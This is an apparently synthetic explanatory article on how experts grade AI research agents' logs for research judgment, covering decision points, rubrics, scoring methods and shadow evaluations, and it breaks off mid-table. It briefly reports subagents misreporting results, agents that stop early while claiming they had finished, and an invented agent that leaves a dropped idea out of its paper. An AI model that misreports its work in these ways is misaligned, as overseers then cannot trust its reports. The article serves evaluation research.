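# Expert review of AI research agents' logs for the quality of their judgment

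## What experts are asked to judge in a research agent's record

An AI research agent is a large language model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line, a web browser and rented processors, and can work on a research project for hours or days without a person directing each step. Given a question, it produces a paper, some code and a long log of what it did. In expert review, people who know the field read the log and grade the agent's decisions. They judge whether it chose sensible experiments, whether it read the results correctly, and whether it dropped an idea too early or pursued it for too long. Most studies that grade agents this way date from 2025 and 2026, although people in medicine and finance have reviewed past decisions from records for much longer.

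Expert review of agents' judgment is pressing because AI developers say they now hand a good deal of research work to agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an R&D Automation Index, its own estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads. In *rTaste*, a study of the experiments that agents propose, Kanke (2026) notes that leading laboratories report agents writing much of their code and supporting a fast-growing number of experiments. Kanke contrasts this with a risk assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which looked at agents inside four leading laboratories in February and March 2026. By Kanke's account, METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. That finding does not show whether the agents would have made those decisions well.

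Forecasts of AI progress also depend on the answer. In *TasteVal*, a benchmark of skill at designing and interpreting experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) put their estimate of that skill into an existing forecasting model and assumed that the recent trend would continue. The model's median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, but it gives an idea of how much a forecast can depend on such a measurement.

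### What a run leaves behind

A *trajectory* is everything an agent did on one project, in order: its reasoning, actions, results and files. The *transcript*, or log, is the trajectory's written record, which a reviewer can read. The *write-up* is the paper or report the agent produces at the end.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 of model usage to work on questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. One agent had to design an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The record of the run includes the raw text of every call to the language model, a running research log, the code and the results of a great many experiments. It also includes messages from subagents (further instances of the model, each working on a narrower job),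 some of which misreported results until the main agent caught the error. The agent revised its paper over ten rounds using feedback from AI reviewing tools, and the record contains these reviews, the successive drafts and the final paper. A software fault reset the session fourteen times, and after each reset the agent continued from its project files and a short summary of the error. A reviewer therefore has to track what information the agent still had when it made each choice.

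The size of an agent's record can also be measured by counting the choices in it. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, collected 350 complete trajectories in which agents trained other language models. They define an experimental decision as a choice that determines the course of action in an experiment, such as selecting the training data or revising a strategy after an evaluation. A language model marked these decisions and produced 90,738 decision records, or about 259 per trajectory if the count covers all 350. About 55% of the decision records refer to more than one of the agent's messages, and 57% of the messages they refer to are relevant to more than one decision. The reason for a choice may appear in one place, the command that carries it out in another, and the result much further down the log.

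People who use agents every day also have trouble recovering what an agent decided and why. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve researchers and research engineers for *Atlas*, and all twelve described this problem. Their agent runs lasted from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. Suh and colleagues imagine an overnight run that produces 46 experiments and 166 reports. During the run, the agent narrows six families of models to two and adopts a scoring threshold that rejects partly correct answers. Readers need to know about both choices to interpret the findings.

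Each of those choices is a *decision point*, a place in a trajectory where the agent could reasonably have done something else and the difference would have mattered to the outcome. This definition is narrower than the one Zheng and colleagues use. An agent makes hundreds of choices in a long run, and experts should skip the many that have no serious alternative or make no difference to the outcome.

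### Judgment, engineering skill and luck

*Research judgment* is skill in choosing what to test, how to test it, what to conclude and when to change course. *Research taste* is the part of that skill used to choose directions and experiments before their results are known. Kanke uses "taste" in this narrow sense, while Jaffe and Sherburn also include the interpretation of results. *TastyBench toward measuring research taste in LLM*, an early research update on the forum LessWrong, applies the term more broadly to the intuitions and good judgment that guide a researcher's decisions. The narrow sense is more useful to a reviewer because it covers only choices that an expert can grade without seeing their results.

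Engineering skill, which covers writing code, debugging it and getting experiments to run, is separate from judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn, who credit a 2026 paper by Huang for this distinction, designed their benchmark to separate the two. The model under test only describes experiments and reads reports on them, while a second model, the same in every run, writes and executes all the code. Human experts used the same coding model and had the same 40 hours on one graphics processor. Differences in the final score should therefore come mostly from how experiments are chosen and interpreted. On this benchmark, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the experts, reaching comparable scores with 2.3 times less computation (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

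An ordinary log doesn't separate the idea from its implementation, because the same agent thinks up the experiment and codes it. When an experiment shows no effect, the idea may have been wrong, the test too weak, or the code faulty, and a reviewer has to work out which.

In a hypothetical case, an agent has six days to make a small language model better at answering medical questions. Its first idea is to train the model on worked explanations instead of bare answers. This would raise accuracy from 60% to 64%, but the agent can't know that yet. In hour five, it trains one model each way and tests each on a separate random set of 200 questions. The scores are 60.5% with explanations and 61% without. The agent writes in its notes that the hypothesis is false and spends the remaining days on the wording of prompts. Its paper reports a gain of 1.5 points from a new prompt format and never mentions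 worked explanations.

The test in hour five used too few questions to reliably detect the 4-point gain the agent was looking for. With 200 questions, each model's accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between the two has a standard error of about 4.9 points, which is larger than the gain itself. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a test of this size would detect a true 4-point gain only about 13 times in 100. Statisticians call this chance the test's *power*, and they call a test with so little power *underpowered*. To detect the gain 80 times in 100, the agent would have needed about 2,300 questions for each model, even ignoring variation between training runs.

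The code worked and both models trained properly, but the agent concluded that there was no effect after running a test that was very unlikely to detect one. A reviewer can catch this mistake without knowing that the true gain is 4 points. The reviewer only needs to ask how large a gain would have been worth having, see that the test was too small to detect it, and check whether the agent had enough time and test questions for a larger one.

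Luck also affects the outcome. In roughly 13 repetitions out of 100, the same weak test would have shown a significant gain, and the agent would have kept its good idea and written a better paper with no better judgment. An agent that tests its idea properly may learn that the idea was wrong and have little to show for six days of work. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues do not count eventual success as proof that the decisions along the way were good. Their data give some support to this rule. They kept only trajectories in which the agent had substantially improved the model it was training, yet 7.58% of the decision records were still graded as problematic, or around 20 per project if the records cover every trajectory. The grader was a language model that voted three times on each decision, so human experts might find quite a different rate.

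The first half of the invented case is plausible. Kirgis and colleagues report that their agents also retired hypotheses after small, underpowered tests, although the agents presented the negative results openly in their papers.

### The score, the paper and the log

Three people could assess the medical-questions project and come away with three different verdicts, none of them mistaken.

Someone who looks only at the metric learns that accuracy rose by 1.5 points. This kind of check takes little effort, is repeatable, and may be enough for a task with a fixed goal. With enough runs, it can even provide some evidence about judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn had each model attempt each of eight tasks six times, which gives good and bad luck a chance to even out. But an average over many runs does not identify the decision that went wrong in one of them. Much research also lacks a fixed goal. *Measuring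 AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists ambiguous objectives, longer time horizons and messier feedback among the features of real research that benchmarks don't fully capture. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI across the stages of research, adds that ideas, code, experiments and manuscripts are too different for one metric to cover, and that systems can do well on measurable proxies while experts find their output shallow or incremental.

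A conference reviewer gets the write-up and considers whether its claims are new, important and supported by the evidence in it. Such a reviewer might reasonably accept the paper on prompt formats. Reviewers can't object to a botched experiment that the paper leaves out, and they check only some of what it includes. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. The essay *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* cites the physicist Richard Feynman's warning, in his Nobel lecture, that polished papers conceal blind alleys. For AI-assisted research, the essay recommends recording consequential choices and rejected alternatives at the time.

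Only a reviewer who reads the log can see what the agent did partway through its run, and there is some direct evidence that this access helps. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) compared auditors who had only the finished paper with auditors who also had the logs and code. The second group identified all four of the flaws under study significantly more accurately. One of the flaws was post-hoc selection, which means running many experiments and reporting only those that came out well. The log lists every result, so an auditor can compare the full set with the results in the paper. However, these auditors were language models, and their task was to detect specific flaws. Whether an agent gave up on an idea too soon is less clear-cut, and two competent people may disagree about it.

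Reading the log does not replace measuring the agent's results or reviewing its paper, because an agent can make defensible choices for six days and still end with no improvement in the metric and a dull paper.

### Reliability and validity

A grade for research judgment is only useful if it is reliable and valid. It is reliable if independent reviewers give the same item roughly the same grade, and valid if it tracks good research judgment. Social scientists use the term construct validity, which Transformer's *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* explains as the degree to which a test provides evidence about the real-world phenomenon it is meant to measure. For example, a race to finish a sudoku has poor construct validity as a test of who is smarter.

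If one expert calls the agent's decision in hour five a serious error and another calls it a sensible shortcut, reliability is low, and the grade depends more on the reviewer than on the agent. Peer review has this problem on a large scale. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent a set of papers to two separate committees, and according to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

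Experts can agree without grading the agent's judgment. Both might give the project high marks because accuracy went up in the end, and their matching grades would then measure the outcome. A single reviewer's grade cannot have high validity if its reliability is low, because in classical test theory a score's correlation with any other variable is at most the square root of the score's reliability. If the grades of two interchangeable reviewers correlate at 0.25, one reviewer's grade can correlate with true quality at 0.5 at most.

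Validity is harder to establish than reliability because research decisions have no answer key. Anthropic faced this problem when it built TASTE, a benchmark of experienced safety researchers' preferences among research proposals. It saw no alternative to using human judgment as the ground truth for tasks this hard to verify, but people often disagreed, so it concentrated on cases where they agreed. This is a reasonable way to get a reliable benchmark, but the people who agree may still be wrong, and it leaves out the contested decisions, where an expert's opinion might be most useful.

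AI evaluations often don't clearly define what they measure. *Measuring what matters*, the Oxford Internet Institute's review of language model benchmarks, reports that roughly half of them test abstract things such as "reasoning" without a clear, uncontested definition, and that only 16% use statistical tests in their comparisons. Research judgment is just as abstract, so someone has to write down which choices count and what a good one looks like before two experts can grade it in the same way.

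## Rubrics: scoring single decisions or the whole project

A *rubric* is a written scoring guide that lists the qualities to grade and describes what earns each grade. A reviewer applies a *decision-level rubric* to each decision point separately, producing a list of grades, and a *holistic rubric* once, to the whole trajectory or write-up. Decision-level grading takes more preparation, because someone has to find the decisions, write criteria for them and work out how to combine the grades. Choices at each of these steps can change a project's score, even if all the reviewers read the log the same way.

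### Finding the decision points

A log comes divided into messages, tool calls and files, and none of these units matches a decision. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary annotation software doesn't represent steps or tool calls, so people who label agents' records are unsure what the smallest unit should be. The paper's tool reproduced all 235 units from an earlier manual study, which is a useful check on the software but doesn't show that the earlier study divided the record sensibly.

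For RSI-Prime, the collection of 350 model-training trajectories, Zheng and colleagues developed a procedure for finding decisions that span several messages. They divide each decision into three parts. The *analysis* is the reasoning behind the choice, the *choice* is the action the agent decides to take, and the *execution* is how the agent carries it out and the result.

A language model annotator reads the trajectory in windows of complete interaction rounds. When it finds material that seems to concern an earlier choice, it retrieves the original messages and links the new material to the same decision. If the connection is still unclear when the window ends, the annotator marks the material as pending and looks at it again in the next window, to avoid splitting a decision in two. Three independent checks then examine each version of the annotations for completeness, supporting evidence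 and sensible boundaries. If the annotations pass fewer than two checks, the annotator goes through that stretch of the log again.

Zheng and colleagues also had people audit 400 randomly drawn decision records. Two annotators reviewed each record alongside the source messages, the model's labels and its reasons for them. They accepted or rejected each part, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. In the end, they accepted 395 of the 400 decisions as properly identified and 390 of the quality judgments. However, approving a finished answer with its reasons attached is easier than dividing up and grading a raw log, and a plausible rationale may have swayed the annotators. The sample also included only decisions the model had already found, so, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, the audit can't estimate how many the model missed.

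The 90,738 records include continuations of the same choice from one window to the next, so the number of distinct choices is smaller. About 18% of the records concern runtime support, such as managing storage or repairing the software environment, and many of those have little to do with research judgment.

Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, use a stricter definition for projects run by people. They reconstruct decisions from Git, which programmers use to save successive versions of their code as "commits". A change counts as a research decision if it alters the proposed method, how the researchers evaluate it, or the settings and components they vary to see what each contributes. Trying many values of one parameter counts as one decision, however many commits it takes. Fixing a bug doesn't count unless the fix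 changes the science. By these rules, 57% of the commits in the 599 projects they annotated contain no research decision, and the median project has 15 decisions. RSI-Prime has about 259 records per trajectory. The projects differ in kind, but much of that gap probably comes from the counting rules.

Each entry in this dataset contains a description of the decision, the commits behind it and code excerpts that support it. A program checks that every excerpt matches the stored code exactly and rejects any decision left without valid evidence. Reviewers of agents could similarly require an exact quotation from the log for each decision they grade.

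To compare two decisions, Gong and colleagues describe each as an operation on a component, with specifications. In "replace the optimizer with AdamW", the component is the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training), the operation is replacement and the specification is AdamW. A reviewer can use this format to look for alternatives, such as working on another component, comparing two optimizers before replacing one, or picking a different replacement. If no alternative would have been both reasonable and consequential, that place in the log isn't a decision point.

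### What a list of actions leaves out

Some of the worst research decisions don't appear in the log as actions. An agent may never run the one experiment that would have settled its question. Or it may spend four days on a failing idea without considering whether to stop. The log from those days will contain many messages, but in all of them the agent is carrying out a choice it made on the first day.

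The Git method has this weakness too. Gong and colleagues label each decision as retained, superseded or abandoned, and "retained" covers anything still in effect at the end of the recorded history. A dead end that the researchers never left would get the same label as their best idea. The annotation instructions also forbid the model to invent intentions or failed experiments. This guards against fabrication, but the data can't include an experiment that someone considered and never coded.

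One way to find omissions is to map how the parts of the agent's reasoning connect. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, do this with Corral, their framework for testing agents in eight scientific domains, which range from molecular simulation to working out the structure of an unknown compound. They had a language model label passages in each trace (the record of a run) as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, update of belief or commitment to a conclusion. The model then linked related passages, such as a test and the hypothesis it examines. A hypothesis with no test attached is an untested claim, and a result the agent never takes into account is ignored evidence. Untested claims appeared in 53% of traces and ignored evidence in 68%.

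Those rates come from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models have since overtaken, and they don't measure how much harm the omissions did. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of traces, in the domains where they mainly had to carry out a known procedure. An unused result may be harmless in such work, so an expert would still have to decide which omissions mattered.

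Ríos-García and colleagues also had human experts diagnose traces, using a different scheme. Two experts discussed some calibration traces and then annotated 773 between them, with one expert per trace. They worked through each trace in order and attached at least one marker to every eligible step. The markers cover positive behaviours such as attempts at validation, failures such as hallucinations or unnecessary tool use, and neutral states. They describe the agent's behaviour in detail, but they identify its type without grading how good each decision was. Each marker must also be attached to a step, so something missing from the trace is more naturally noted in the free-text comments that the experts could add on the whole trace.

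The map of links also can't show that the agent failed to think of an obvious hypothesis, only that the agent never tested one it had stated. To catch such an omission, the reviewer needs a list of hypotheses that doesn't come from the log.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoHRS, a framework that measures how closely an agent's idea, experiment plan or write-up matches the human researchers' version from a published paper. A language model turns the human version into a checklist, people revise it, and another model checks the agent's work for each item, marking absent ones "No". In experiment design, agents got a "No" on more than half of the items in four of the five dimensions graded, including the choice of baselines (existing methods to compare against) and the evaluation protocol.

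A checklist like this detects experiments that the agent never planned, but it also penalises choices that differ from the human authors' and are just as good. For example, an agent loses the point if it picks a different dataset of equal quality. AutoHRS measures similarity to human researchers, which is only a rough guide to judgment.

For expert review, the reviewer could write a more suitable list after reading the task and before opening the log. It would name a handful of experiments that a competent researcher should either run or have a reason to skip. The reviewer would then look for each one in the log and grade any unexplained absence as a decision. For dead ends, the reviewer could add decision points at fixed times. At the end of each day of a six-day project, for example, the reviewer could grade the agent's choice to continue with its main idea or drop it, even if the agent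 wrote nothing about that choice.

### Criteria for a single decision

Zheng and colleagues grade all three parts of a decision: whether the agent interpreted its information correctly, whether the action suited the goals and constraints at the time, and whether the agent carried it out faithfully. The third check partly tests engineering skill. In one of their examples, an agent failed in execution when it decided to mix its training data in a ratio of 55 to 45 and then built a mixture with a different ratio. In another, an agent showed poor judgment on a small matter when it wasted time downloading a large software package over a connection it knew to be slow, although it had a copy on disk.

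A rubric for research judgment can leave out most of the execution and split the rest into narrower criteria. Six criteria cover most of what an expert would want to grade.

The reviewer first notes what the agent knew when it made the choice, including the task, the results so far and whatever remained in its working memory after any reset. The reviewer then grades how the agent used this information and whether it looked for more that was easy to get.

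**Alternatives considered.** The reviewer compares the agent's choice with the best option that a competent researcher would have seen. Listing several options in the log should add little to the score by itself, since an agent that lists three and picks the worst has made a worse decision than one that goes straight to the best. Similarly, Si and colleagues require each item in their write-up checklists to come with a plausible alternative, and they prioritize choices that another competent author might have made differently.

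**Expected value of the test.** A test is worth running if its result could change what the agent does next. Decision theory gives this a number:

value of a test = (expected gain if the agent sees the result and then picks the best action) − (expected gain from the best action without the test)

In the hypothetical medical-questions project, suppose the agent could reasonably estimate a 30% chance that worked explanations would add 4 points of accuracy and a 70% chance that they would add nothing. It has time to pursue either explanations or prompt formats, and it expects prompt formats to add 1.5 points. Without a test, it should choose prompt formats, because explanations would add only 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points on average. A perfect test of whether explanations help would raise the expected gain to 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 2.25 points, so the test would be worth 0.75 points.

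The agent's test used 200 questions and had a 13% chance of detecting the 4-point gain. If the agent pursues explanations only after a statistically significant improvement, a useless idea also passes 2.5% of the time. The expected gain is then 0.3 × (0.13 × 4 + 0.87 × 1.5) + 0.7 × 0.975 × 1.5, or about 1.57 points, so the small test is worth 0.07 points. A test with 2,300 questions for each model would detect the gain 80% of the time and be worth 0.57 points. Reviewers will rarely know the probabilities this exactly, but rough guesses are often enough to show that a test had little chance of changing the agent's decision.

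**Resources used.** The reviewer weighs the value of the test against the time, computation and money it used, relative to what the agent had left. An extra hour of testing matters much more on the last afternoon of a six-day project than on the first day.

The reviewer judges the agent's interpretation of the evidence by checking whether the agent's conclusion follows from its results, and whether the agent considered that noise or faulty code might explain them.

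The criterion for **timing of stopping** has to penalise both abandoning an idea too early and persisting with it for too long. The reviewer estimates whether another day on the idea would have been worth more than the best other use of that day. Agents can also end the whole project too soon. In *PaperBench*, a test of whether agents can replicate published machine-learning papers, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) read several of their agents' logs and found that all but one of the models frequently stopped before their time ran out, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve.

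Terms like "good" and "adequate" mean different things to different reviewers, so each grade needs a *behavioural anchor*, a description of what the agent did to earn it. Anchors for reading the evidence might look like this:

| Grade | What the reviewer finds in the log |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's conclusion contradicts its own results, or the agent ignores a result that bears directly on the choice. |
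| 1 | The agent reports the result correctly but concludes more than the result can support, and acts on that conclusion. |
| 2 | The agent's conclusion is no stronger than the evidence allows, but the agent overlooks a likely rival explanation that it could have checked cheaply. |
| 3 | The agent's conclusion is no stronger than the evidence allows, and the agent either checks the likeliest rival explanation or notes that it is unresolved and plans accordingly. |

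The agent in hour five gets a 1 because, although it reported both scores correctly, it declared the hypothesis false, which the test couldn't show. If it had written that the test was too small to tell and planned a larger one for later, it would have earned a 3. If it had written that the test was too small but then dropped the idea for good, it might still get a 3 for reading the evidence but lose its marks for when it chose to stop.

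Worked examples on either side of a boundary between two scores help reviewers apply the anchors consistently. Gong and colleagues include ten such examples in the rubric their model judges use to compare a predicted research decision with the real one. When the real decision was to replace the optimizer with AdamW and the prediction was to compare AdamW with the current optimizer first, the prediction gets 2 out of 2 for the component and 1 out of 2 for the operation.

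They then checked the rubric on predictions written to earn a particular total out of 4. Two judge models scored paraphrases of the real decision at 4 and unrelated decisions at about 0.1. Predictions written to earn a 2 received 2.39 from one judge and 2.68 from the other, either because the judges were generous or because the predictions were closer to the real decisions than intended. Human reviewers may well have the same difficulty with the middle grades, so most of the worked examples should illustrate those grades.

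Reviewers also need a label for cases they can't judge. Zheng and colleagues allow "uncertain" and "not applicable", but their summary sorts records into only two groups. A record counts as high-quality if the analysis and the choice are both "reasonable" and the execution is at least "uncertain". Every other record counts as problematic, including those where the three votes produced no majority. So the 7.58% of records they class as problematic include some unclear cases as well as clear mistakes.

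### From ten grades to one score

Suppose a reviewer finds ten decision points in the medical-questions project and gives each a grade from 0 to 3, which is the lowest of its grades on the individual criteria. The decision to drop worked explanations gets a 0, because the agent gave up the idea for good when it had more than five days left and could have run a far better test. The reviewer also weights each decision by how much depended on it at the time, and the weights add up to 20.

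| Decision | Grade | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets aside separate questions for testing | 3 | 1 |
| 2. Picks worked explanations as its first idea | 3 | 2 |
| 3. Drops explanations after the 200-question test | 0 | 8 |
| 4. Turns to prompt formats without listing other ideas | 2 | 1 |
| 5. Chooses six varied formats to compare | 3 | 1 |
| 6. Investigates a suspicious score and finds a bug | 3 | 1 |
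| 7. Repeats the comparison after fixing the bug | 3 | 1 |
| 8. Rejects a format that helps on only one topic | 3 | 1 |
| 9. Checks the best format on fresh questions | 3 | 1 |
| 10. Leaves explanations out of the paper | 1 | 3 |

One early error made the agent lose its best idea, yet the mean grade is 24/10 = 2.4 out of 3, or 80%, which looks like the score of a competent project with a few lapses. The error barely shows in the mean because six of the ten grades are for careful work on prompts.

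The minimum grade is 0, which does show that something went badly wrong. The *consequence-weighted* score multiplies each grade by its weight, adds the products and divides by the total weight. Here it is 29/20 = 1.45, or 48%. The three methods can rank projects differently, as two more invented projects show:

| Project | Mean | Minimum | Consequence-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, with one costly error | 2.40 | 0 | 1.45 |
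| Ten decisions, all graded 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Nine decisions graded 3 and one with a weight of 1 graded 0 | 2.70 | 0 | 2.85 |

The medical-questions project has a higher mean grade than the one with ten grades of 2, although an expert would probably prefer the steadier project. The minimum ranks those two correctly but doesn't distinguish a ruinous mistake from a trivial one. It also tends to be lower for projects with more decisions. If every decision independently had a 7.58% chance of a failing grade, a project with ten decisions would contain at least one failure about 55% of the time, and a project with 259 would almost certainly contain one. The minimum is therefore useful only for a short list of decisions that mattered, and even then one reviewer's harsh grade can determine the result.

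The mean also depends on how finely the reviewer divides the log into decisions. If the reviewer finds ten more routine decisions in the work on prompts and gives each a 3, the mean rises from 2.4 to 2.7, even though the agent did nothing differently.

A weighted tree avoids this problem. PaperBench uses one, in which each large requirement branches into smaller ones until the judge can pass or fail each of the smallest, the *leaves*. The score of any larger requirement is the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

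S(parent) = [w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₖSₖ] / [w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ]

Here S₁ to Sₖ are the scores of the k smaller requirements and w₁ to wₖ are their weights. The calculation starts at the leaves and works up to a single score for the project.

The ten decisions fit into a tree with three branches. Work on explanations (decisions 2 and 3) has a weight of 10 and a score of (2 × 3 + 8 × 0)/10 = 0.6. Work on prompts (decisions 4 to 9) has a weight of 6 and a score of 17/6, or about 2.83. Set-up and reporting (decisions 1 and 10) has a weight of 4 and a score of (1 × 3 + 3 × 1)/4 = 1.5. The total is (10 × 0.6 + 6 × 2.83 + 4 × 1.5)/20 = 1.45, as before. But the work on prompts will now make up 6/20 of the score even if the reviewer divides it into sixty decisions.

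The weights are also judgments, and they are easy to distort. A reviewer who already knows that explanations would have worked may give decision 3 a weight of 8 for that reason alone, which lets the outcome affect the score. Reviewers should set the weights by what was at stake when the agent chose, ideally before they read how the project ended. They should also keep a decision's weight separate from its grade. Zheng and colleagues similarly note that a step can be critical to finishing a task and still be a poor example to learn from.

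Even a consequence-weighted score lets good grades offset bad ones. If an error made everything after it worthless, a score of 48% is too high, so I would also report the lowest grade among the heavily weighted decisions.

### Where the weights come from

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference and wrote each rubric, including its weights, with one of the paper's original authors. Each rubric took several weeks, from a first reading of the paper to final approval. They kept dividing requirements until an expert familiar with the paper could check each of the smallest ones, called leaves, in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 leaves across the 20 papers. They weighted each requirement by its importance to the paper, not by how difficult it was to program.

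The leaves are of three types. The first requires the agent's results to match those of the paper, the second requires that an experiment ran, and the third requires code that appears correct. Starace and colleagues included the second and third types so that agents could earn partial credit for progress towards a result. The score depends heavily on how much weight each type gets. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 24.4% on the full benchmark with the agent software that suited it best, and 43.4% on a lighter version that grades only the code.

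This way of writing rubrics works for replication because the paper already shows what results the agent should reach. In open-ended research, nobody can list the right results beforehand, and a good agent may take a direction that the rubric's writer never considered. An expert can still write requirements about the process, such as testing the main idea with enough data to detect a worthwhile gain. These requirements must be written just as carefully, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the quality they wanted.

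Si and colleagues instead derived the weights in AutoHRS from ratings. Each checklist item scores 1 for "Yes", 0.5 for "Partial" and 0 for "No". A dimension's score is the average of its items, and the overall score is a weighted average of the dimensions. With equal weights, the overall scores didn't correlate very well with human judgments, so they searched combinations of weights and kept the one with the highest Spearman correlation with those judgments, a measure of how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. For experiment design, the resulting weights were 0.30 for baselines, 0.25 for the evaluation protocol, 0.20 for the set-up, 0.15 for additional analyses and 0.10 for the objective.

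With these weights, the checklist's correlation with human ratings was 0.70 for ideas, 0.64 for experiment plans and 0.68 for write-ups. But the ratings cover a random sample of only 20 examples, and Si and colleagues don't describe a separate set for testing the weights. The reported weights are all multiples of 0.05, and a search in steps of that size would have compared 10,626 combinations for the five dimensions of experiment design. The best of so many combinations will fit 20 examples partly by chance, so the correlation would probably be lower on new ones. Even without that problem, a correlation of 0.64 from 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.85.

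The weights made little difference to the agents' average score. The mean scores on the five dimensions of experiment design were 0.52, 0.31, 0.36, 0.33 and 0.38, which average 0.38 with equal weights and 0.36 with the chosen weights. Weights matter more when an agent does very well on one dimension and very badly on another, as in the medical-questions project.

Choosing weights by correlation can also reproduce the raters' mistakes. The human raters in this study gave each example one overall rating from 0 to 4, and the search adjusted the detailed checklist to agree with those ratings. If the raters were overly impressed by a familiar set of baselines, the search would have given baselines too much weight. This method is a sensible way to make a cheap substitute for holistic ratings, but it can't show that a detailed rubric is better than holistic ratings.

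### Grading the project as a whole

The case for a holistic rubric is that a project's quality depends on how its decisions fit together. An agent with no strategy might test six unrelated ideas for a day each, with a good reason for each test, and never follow up the most promising result. A reviewer who scores the whole project can also give credit for a risky early choice that makes sense only as part of a longer plan.

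PaperBench gives some support to this argument. After reading several logs, Starace and colleagues reported that all of their agents had failed to plan how best to replicate the paper in the limited time. The thousands of leaves in their rubrics concern the code and results that the agents submitted, so even a detailed rubric can miss a weakness that is obvious to someone reading the log. The agents date from 2024 and early 2025, and the finding is weak evidence of how well current agents plan.

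Medical schools have a similar dispute over clinical skills examinations. A student sees a series of patients, often played by actors, while an examiner either ticks off actions on a checklist or gives a global rating of the whole encounter. Critics usually complain that checklists favour thoroughness over expertise. An experienced doctor who reaches the diagnosis in three questions may score lower than a student who asks all twenty on the list. A rubric with many items for routine checks could likewise give a strong research agent too low a score, because the agent may have good reason to skip some of them.

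The main weakness of grading a project as a whole is that a reviewer's general impression can bias their judgment of its parts, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. An agent that writes a clear, confident paper may get credit for careful experiments it never ran. Grading each decision separately doesn't remove this effect, but it does require the reviewer to identify and grade particular choices.

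A single overall grade also hides the reasons behind it. Two reviewers may both give a project 2 out of 4, one because the question was dull and the other because the main test was too small. They appear to agree, but a developer can't tell from their grades which problem to fix. The conference review form, which Kirgis and colleagues used for their agents' papers, reduces this problem by including several scores and written comments, but each score still covers the whole paper.

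There is little direct evidence about which approach works better for research agents. Si and colleagues compared their checklist with three holistic judges, language models that considered the same dimensions and then gave one overall score. The checklist agreed better with the human ratings at all three stages. For experiment design, its correlation with those ratings was 0.64, against 0.59 for the best holistic judge. But they had fitted the checklist's weights to human ratings and made no similar adjustment to the holistic judges. With 20 examples, a gap of 0.05 could also easily be due to chance. Both methods relied on language models, so the result may not carry over to human experts.

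Zheng and colleagues tested their decision grades by using them to train an agent. They trained one copy of GLM-5.3 on everything the agents did in RSI-Prime and another only on messages whose decisions had passed the quality check. On a benchmark of skill at training other models, the first copy scored 45.61 and the second 48.24. A third copy, trained on steps selected for their importance to the task, scored 43.21. These results suggest that the grades contain useful information about quality. They don't isolate the benefit of grading whole decisions, because the third copy's training data differed in both the unit selected and the reason for selecting it. The 2.6-point gap between the first two copies may also be partly due to chance. They averaged three runs only for the original GLM-5.3, and on one of the six tasks those runs ranged from about 26 to 53.

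Given such thin evidence, it makes sense to collect both kinds of grade separately. The reviewer would grade the decision points first, then grade the whole project on the same scale and explain that grade in a sentence or two. In the medical-questions project, a reviewer might give an overall 1 next to a mean decision grade of 2.4. The explanation would probably mention the abandoned idea, which would suggest that the mean gave that decision too little weight. If the overall grade were low but every important decision had scored well, the reviewer may have noticed a lack of strategy, missed a decision point, or simply disliked the paper.

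## Grading by the authors of an unpublished paper on the same question

Kirgis and colleagues used a design they call a *shadow evaluation*. An agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public and writes its own paper without seeing the original or its findings. The original paper's authors, who have already spent months on the question, then grade the agent's work as a whole, as they would a conference submission. After the grading, Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to find out which decisions had led to the grades.

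Because the original paper is unpublished, the agent can't have memorised the answer in training and can't look it up. The graders also know the question far better than most conference reviewers would. But few such papers and authors are available, and each one takes a lot of work. The same team had defended that trade-off two months earlier in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). They argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI does in practice, because they favour precisely defined tasks with automatic grading.

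### The two questions

One question came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They asked whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be split into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits are independent, and a test on a behaviour it hadn't trained for.

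The other question, from the University of Toronto, was the one about an alarm for models that predict from tables of data. These models, of which TabPFN is the best known, take in labelled examples and predict new cases without further training. The alarm had to ignore harmless changes in the data and use something specific to this kind of model.

The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped to set the budgets. Both agents were Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a *scaffold* (software that gives a model its tools and instructions and lets it start subagents). By the original five-day deadline, the agents had handed in papers that their own reviewing subagent still rated "Weak Reject", so the team gave them a sixth day. The team also asked for a rewrite because the first versions were nearly unreadable.

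### What the authors wrote

The authors used the NeurIPS review form, on which an overall 2 means "Reject" and a 1 means "Strong Reject".

| Criterion | Personas | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
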